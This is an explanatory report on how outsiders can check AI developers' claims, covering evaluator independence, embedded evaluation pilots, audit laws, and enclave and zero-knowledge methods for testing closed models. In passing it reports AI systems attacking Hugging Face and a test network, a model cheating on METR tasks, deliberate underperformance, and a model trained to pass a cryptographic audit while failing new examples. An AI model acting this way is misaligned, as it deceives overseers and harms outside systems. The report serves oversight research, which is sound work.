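Both accounts could be true. The Copenhagen team's conversations may never have reached Anthropic's biologists or Claude's training data, and the biologists may still have steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes. Similar findings are weak evidence of copying, because research groups often reach the same result at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did with VP ≠ VNP. If the Copenhagen team found the same system independently, its work makes the finding more credible but weakens Anthropic's claim to have discovered something new.

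Settling the dispute would take different kinds of evidence. Dated files could establish when the Copenhagen team had its result. Only Anthropic's records could show what instructions its staff gave the agents, including which leads to follow. To rule out any influence from the team's conversations, an auditor would also need to examine the training data and the company's access logs.

### Novelty, autonomy and success rates

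Outsiders can usually verify a result if they have the right equipment or expertise. They can often verify that the result is new, but they can rarely verify how independently the model worked or how often it succeeds.

Novelty is easiest to check for a famous problem. Complexity theorists had been trying to prove VP ≠ VNP for decades and would almost certainly have noticed an earlier proof. The answer to an obscure question may already be in an old paper in the model's training data, so somebody has to search the literature. An expert can also judge how much of a method is new. Yuen recognised that the AI's proof built on Yuen's own 2016 paper, using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew.

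How much a model did on its own is much harder to check unless outsiders can use the model. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The public can use Astra, so a sceptic who had their prompts could repeat the attempt, as long as the model couldn't look up the published answer.

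Nobody outside the developer can do the same with an internal model. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that Claude discovered the proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean code, while staff helped improve the presentation. Checking the Lean code can't confirm that division of labour. Even Aaronson, who knew about the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture weeks before its announcement, doesn't know how much Physical Superintelligence's software contributed compared with the Claude model.

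Calculating a success rate requires counting failures, which developers seldom publish. After OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. For the October release, OpenAI itself said it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). It published results for 372 of them, or about 9.3%, and considers 63% of those 372 fully solved, so the rate of full solutions is about 5.9%.

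Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45% that OpenAI had announced earlier. Both figures depend on which problems the company chose, so neither is a general success rate for the model. If a company published its list of problems before the model started, anyone could later count the solutions. But outsiders would still have to trust that the company hadn't already tried the problems in private and dropped the ones its model couldn't solve.

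AGMAI is an independent group that advises OpenAI, and its members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies agreed, mathematicians could run the same problems themselves and count the failures.

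## Who the outside evaluators are and how far they depend on the companies

The public has to rely on outside evaluators to check most claims about closed models, although anyone with Lean can check a published proof. An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. Most evaluators depend on the companies, if only for access.

Most outside assessments still use only public information and released products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a company shares more, it usually negotiates a separate contract with the evaluator, whose terms are rarely public. The company can then influence when the evaluator works, what it examines and what it publishes.

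### Who pays and who grants access

The British government pays for AISI, so no AI company can cut its budget. But AISI needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release or with its safeguards off. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the British and American institutes among the testers of o3, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a commercial firm now called Irregular. OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and release candidates.

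Public funding doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will publish useful results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AISI had reported results for five models without naming them, so nobody could use the results to check a particular company's claims. But AISI did name OpenAI's Astra models when it reported the models' attacks on its hardest network.

METR is a non-profit that relies on donations. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits from them.

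In its first year, Apollo Research had a contract with the British institute and also worked with AI companies (Apollo Research, 2024). By December 2024 it had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting work with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) also reports that the organization was still looking for donors who would commit to seven-figure sums, and that its leaders spent a lot of time on fundraising. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting its partners, though this is not evidence that Apollo softened any finding.

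Commercial testers can avoid some of these problems by testing released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models. The firm writes its own benchmarks, runs each new release on them and publishes every result, so a developer can't hide a bad one. Gray Swan estimates a 1.4% chance that a single attack gets past the chemical weapons safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The firm keeps its questions private to prevent contamination, so readers can't check them.

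Academics often work in the same way. Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models and published the scores. They noted that other researchers could not corroborate the tests that METR and Apollo had run on models before release.

Companies also recruit individual experts. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI hires dozens of specialists in fields such as biological weapons and disinformation to provoke its models into bad behaviour, and that some decline the pay. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such experts as giving "structured input" to the company's own assessment. OpenAI draws the conclusion, so these experts are closer to consultants than to independent judges.

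Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators have little time before a release and often share one connection with a usage cap. These conditions make long tests nearly impossible. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to get through AISI's hardest network, so 12 consecutive runs would take almost eight days.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In 2026, autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished product could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argues that the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by sending requests to a model.

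Anthropic responded to the alarm by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" too. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a list of demands, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the following:

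- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish findings and evidence. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
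- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report.
- Their access should match that of senior employees who do similar assessments.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ between the four, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has described its terms most fully. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' full reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

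Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, which is reasonable as a security check but gives the company a veto over who examines it.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it.

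Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but few evaluators will ever have the chance to turn down so much money.

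The contracts matter most when an evaluator finds something the company would prefer to keep private. METR's two recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two of the OpenAI pilots had these rules:

| Evaluation | What the company may keep out | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, October | Any part, or the whole review | METR reported that Anthropic had removed nothing |
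| METR on Anthropic, November | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether an important finding depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

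The right to explain a redaction is valuable because readers learn that something is missing, though they still can't judge the missing evidence. Transluce's restriction on unreleased models is the most serious, since outsiders have no other way to test those models. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but the public won't know what the committee read.

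Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning may be most useful when OpenAI doesn't want to confirm it.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations,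 that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right on that point. Still, the pilots give outsiders far more access than they usually get. The pilots meet the Forum's demand for several evaluators, but not its demands on access and publication. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second.

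### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Between Altman's promise and the pilots, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

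The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and a particular message may still have broken a rule on confidential information. To settle the question, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules and how OpenAI had treated similar messages before.

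Whoever is right, the case could make evaluators' work harder. NPR reports that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators rely on such contacts to learn which records exist and what they have overlooked. Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow may now tell evaluators less, to be safe.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

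Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on what the company says.

| Level | Status | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI | Much of the information the company supplies. The findings mainly concern a particular system. |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | Less of the company's word, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole |
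| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions again, but the auditor still can't rule out a serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Not the company's honesty, because the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter |

Suppose a company reports that its model failed at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. An auditor at the first level might rerun the test on a model the company provides, trusting that customers will use the same model. At the second level, the auditor might also read the logs and interview staff to find out whether the company ran other tests, but would have to trust that the logs are complete. To check that, the auditor would need a record the company could not alter, such as an independent account of what its computers had been running.

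METR's October review of Anthropic, which relied on Anthropic's internal report, would be near the bottom of this scale. OpenAI's pilots have some features of the second level, such as access to training records, but each covers a narrow set of questions.

Several people behind this proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, and Brundage runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. Their organisations could benefit if companies had to commission more audits, so their recommendation deserves some caution. But they also rate the best work in their own field at the lowest of four levels, which does little to promote their organisations.

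They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, which can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If a company hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission would remove most of this advantage.

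### The companies' case

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, argues that outside assessments should complement internal ones and can't replace them. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, they can test its claims with their own methods, and they can supply expertise or staff the developer lacks.

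The Forum is right that employees know their systems better than a visitor does, that few outside organisations can do the most difficult work, and that a full replication takes a lot of time and computing. It suggests that assessors concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. It also acknowledges that outsiders who repeat a test often find subtle errors.

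The case is weaker where it suggests that limited confirmation may be enough when a model is far from any dangerous threshold. The company usually decides how far away the model is, using its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model, the company will also ask for too little outside scrutiny. A few random checks of supposedly harmless models would help catch this.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on the quality of outside tests. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. It also asks them to report the budget and to check for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

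The playbook gives two examples of how much these checks matter. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes that involved cheating. In a hacking test by AISI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

OpenAI also asks outside testers to include a run with Codex, its own programming tool, which gives the company some influence over the method. But on tests of dangerous abilities, better software tends to make a model look more dangerous, and a company trying to hide something would not want that result. OpenAI also gives some evaluators the model's reasoning, which METR and Apollo have used since GPT-5.

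The playbook says little about the evaluators' independence and does not discuss who should pay them, how companies should choose them or who controls publication. OpenAI addressed some of this in September, when it published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers follow a similar custom. The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for an exaggerated benchmark score, because an early correction would not put anyone in danger.

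### Why access and good intentions may not be enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) mainly objects that access to a model doesn't make an evaluator's findings sound. METR, for example, had access to GPT-5.4 when it arrived at an estimate of 13 hours, which was too high until people reviewed what the model had done. An evaluator working inside OpenAI without a sound method could be just as wrong as one outside.

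*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that critics question both the state of the science and the field's independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company could present a narrow evaluation as if it covered every risk.

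Money and careers can create conflicts of interest even when evaluators take no fees. METR and Transluce use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose future access if it writes a harsh report.

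Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", a stronger claim than this argument supports. Gaps in a standard can permit a conflict of interest without showing that one changed a result. METR, for one, publicly called Anthropic's case on misalignment inadequate. But the gaps in the rules on jobs and donors would be easy to close, and readers would then not have to guess.

Other critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its supporters consider advanced AI a grave danger, so evaluators with these ties might be too quick to raise the alarm. A donor with shares in an AI company, by contrast, might prefer reassuring findings. These biases may not cancel out, which is a good reason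 to use several evaluators with different backers.

### Lessons from accountants and crash tests

Financial auditing shows how a system in which companies pay their own auditors can work fairly well and how it can fail. Accountants have detailed standards for financial statements, the law requires large listed companies to have an audit, and investors can sue over a bad one. But the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so the firm had a lot to lose from a dispute with Enron.

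The following year, the United States set up a board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made lead partners rotate. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such rules reduce failures but don't eliminate them. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

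*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in which companies lost control over their auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

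The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Random assignment would also be difficult for AI while so few organisations have the necessary skills. A central fund would be easier, and it would let an evaluator criticise a company without losing funding.

Crash testers have solved the problem of access more completely. In the United States, insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which usually buys its test cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't block a test or supply a specially strengthened car. Insurers also have a financial interest in accurate results, because they pay for injuries and repairs.

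But manufacturers can still design for the test, as AI developers can for a benchmark. In 2012, the institute began crashing cars into a barrier that hit only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well in the original. Only one did equally well, which suggests that many manufacturers had prepared for the test more than for real crashes.

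Testers such as Gray Swan can buy released AI products and test them, as crash testers do with cars, but nobody can buy a model that a company uses only internally. A company can also change a closed model at any time, whereas a car stays the same after the tester buys it.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers pay for FINRA, but a government agency supervises it and most brokers can't do business without joining. That membership requirement is FINRA's main strength, and an AI body would lack it if companies could leave after a bad result.

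### Duties to publish and duties to let someone check

Most laws on frontier AI require companies to publish information but don't require them to let anyone verify it. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, describes the state rules in New York, California and Illinois. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, explains the audit requirement.

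| Rules | Start | What companies must publish or report | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and serious incidents within 15 days | No audit requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and serious incidents within 72 hours | No audit requirement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
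| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | A safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

A safety framework is a company's plan for measuring and controlling serious risks. Publishing it lets outsiders compare the company's later conduct with its promises, as METR and Mowshowitz have done with Anthropic. But outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the company's tests were sound or whether its account of them was complete.

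Besides requiring publication, SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects whistleblowers. These rules make lying riskier, but the state can enforce them only if somebody discovers the lie, and without an audit that would probably have to be an employee. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is a small amount for the companies its law covers, since they have annual revenue of $500 million or more.

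Companies that sign the EU code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one that is already safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. In the second case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The AI Act, which is binding, also lets the AI Office request access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so the company can't choose a friendlier evaluator. The Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026.

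Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Even a yearly audit would provide little assurance if the company's framework were weak.

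The auditors will also have to keep up with the models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warns that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Illinois audits start in about 13 months. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 12 times as long by then, and many of today's tests will probably be too easy to show a model's limits.

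## Testing a closed model without revealing the model or the questions

A law requiring an audit doesn't remove a practical conflict between the auditor and the company. An evaluator who tests a closed model usually sends the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them. To keep the questions secret, the evaluator would have to run the model on its own machines, and the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

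Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a problem of mutual privacy, because each side needs something the other has good reason to hide. Developers want to protect their weights and design. Evaluators want to keep their questions out of training data, and some questions about weapons or hacking are dangerous in themselves. Evaluators may also want to hide how they score the answers. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other conditions. The company could hardly have written it without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it runs the model and usually knows when a test is happening.

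Some developers promise not to keep an evaluator's questions, but evaluators may have no way to check. When OpenAI's o3 came out, ARC Prize tested it on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept its fully private set away from OpenAI's servers.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. It also proves which program ran. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to make a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

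When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. Someone who opened the machine and read the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

To prove which program it is running, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The chip signs the hash and sends it to both sides, a step called attestation. An evaluator can build the same program from its public source code, compute its hash and compare the two. The evaluator also sends the chip a new random number to include in its reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a current one.

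This is enough if both sides can read the whole program. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares their balances, announces which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the hash before sending their balance.

An AI test is harder, because the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it may both contain secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out part of its code, as long as the hidden part uses only operations on an approved list. These are basic steps, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. A double-blind test then works like this:

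1. The two sides agree to the test, and one of them starts the enclave. That side can also shut it down but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks for the signed hash and checks it.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can make sure its own code works.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections.
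5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result only to whoever the two sides have chosen.

### The August 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 27 August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Both used Google's cloud and PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined that manages the uploads and approvals.

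AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own questions to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to their own questions.

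The partners published the method but no scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot therefore didn't help the public confirm or refute any claim about Gemini. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other AI companies.

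OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. The computation took just over a minute.

Enclaves add little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, citing measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested newer chips with a 229-billion-parameter model. The protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, although the slowdown could reach 30 to 40% with badly configured software. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

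Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight of the newer chips together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each, but not two trillion. The largest models would need several machines, and Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters as their next milestone.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

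Normally the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but in the pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google could not simply read the memory, because the processor and graphics chip used protection built by Intel and NVIDIA. However, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied partly on Google to confirm that the right software was running.

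AVERI also could not rebuild Google's operating system to check its hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process.

The most serious gap was in the code that runs Gemini. Google would have had to rewrite parts of it to use only open operations, which the team considered too much work for a pilot. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore could not inspect all the code or limit it to the approved list, which is the safeguard against hidden code copying the questions.

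Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true if the uninspected code didn't copy the prompts and Google's attestation service worked honestly. There is no sign that either failed, and Google had little to gain from cheating on a test that used a small, year-old model and would produce no public score. It would have more to gain if a test could delay the release of a new flagship model. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce this risk. The 2024 rehearsal used Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the British institute.

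Even with these gaps, an enclave protects evaluators' questions much better than a promise to delete them. ARC Prize refused to test Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic insisted on keeping the prompts. An enclave might have satisfied ARC Prize, but Anthropic would have had to agree not to keep the prompts from that test.

### Other ways to keep a secret

The alternatives to enclaves differ in what they hide and whom people have to trust.

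| Method | What the developer sees | Who sees the weights | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Neither questions nor answers | Only the developer | The chipmaker, the cloud company and any uninspected code |
| Hashed answers | The questions, but not the correct answers | Only the developer | The experts who wrote the answers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The questions | Only the developer | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
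| Neutral body | Neither questions nor answers | The neutral body, if it runs the model itself | The neutral body |

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing a test's questions with only the hashes of the correct answers. A question might ask for the standard name of a chemical. A tester puts the question to a model, hashes the reply and compares it with the published hash. If they match, the reply was correct; otherwise, the tester learns only that this reply was wrong. To set the test, several experts separately answer each question and hash their answers. An organiser keeps the questions on which the hashes agree, without seeing the answers.

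The method works only for short, exact answers, because a correct reply with one extra letter has a different hash. It can't grade a plan or a computer program. The answers must also be hard to guess. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a hash that takes one processor core about a minute to compute. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take that core a week, but 1,000 cores could do it in ten minutes. An attacker could also ask a model for its 100 best guesses and try those first, which would take one core less than two hours. The developer can still read the questions, pay its own experts to answer them and train a model on the results.

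### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a given result without revealing the secret data used. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) applied the idea to test results. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and produces a proof that those weights gave those answers. Anyone with the right software can check the proof without trusting a chipmaker.

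Computing time has been the main obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) reports that existing systems needed hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. It proposes checking samples of the computation instead, which takes milliseconds. All the forgeries the researchers tried on Llama-2-7B failed, but this is weaker evidence than a proof because someone may think of a better forgery.

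Full proofs have also become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of output from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test with 2,500 questions, as many as Humanity's Last Exam has, would cost $160 and take 64 hours on the same chip. Proving the output still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The longest text Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens, whereas Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview up to three million tokens per question on that exam.

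Sable isn't suitable for closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the computation. An outsider could work out the weights after about 20,000 proofs, which is eight runs of a 2,500-question test. Sable could still help people who use an open model through a hosting company check that the company is running the published weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes for comparison, does hide the weights. It has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. It handles about 111 tokens per second on one chip. By default, each proof covers only one token of the model's reply, though an optional setting checks the whole reply against a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version for commercial services that needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model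 of Maverick's size.

Sable and FlashProve both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary calculations can come out slightly differently from one run to the next. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. This may have little effect on scores, since Solberg found differences of at most 1.7 points on two standard benchmarks for two related models. However, the proof applies to the whole-number version, and customers may be using the original.

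A larger problem for evaluators is that the developer needs the questions to produce the proof, so the proof protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits assumed the developer could see the entire audit.

### A neutral examiner

The least technical solution is to give both the model and the questions to a third party that both sides trust. In July 2026, the American standards agency NIST (2026) launched such a programme. Outside experts submit unpublished data and a task, companies submit models, and NIST scores all the models in the same way. The agency keeps the data in a closed system so that nobody can use it for training.

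The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they won't settle claims about hacking or biological weapons. Because participation is voluntary, a company expecting a bad result can stay away. NIST's announcement names no AI companies that have joined. A company also has to submit its model to someone else, and that requirement already makes developers reluctant to work with evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control to an intermediary, which would also have to be unbiased. A foreign company might not see an American agency as neutral.

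### What a verified score leaves open

Even if an enclave works perfectly, a published score shows only that a particular model got that score on a particular test, not whether the test has construct validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). AVERI's prompts could all be new to Gemini and still reveal little about how it behaves in a long conversation with a determined attacker.

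A company can exploit the gap between a test and ordinary use. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered a model's training data so that the model passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The proof was sound, but it covered only a fixed set of audit questions. An evaluator can defend against this by choosing questions at random after the company has committed to its weights, because the company then can't prepare the model for them. Luck and colleagues also designed a general procedure that they prove meets stricter security requirements.

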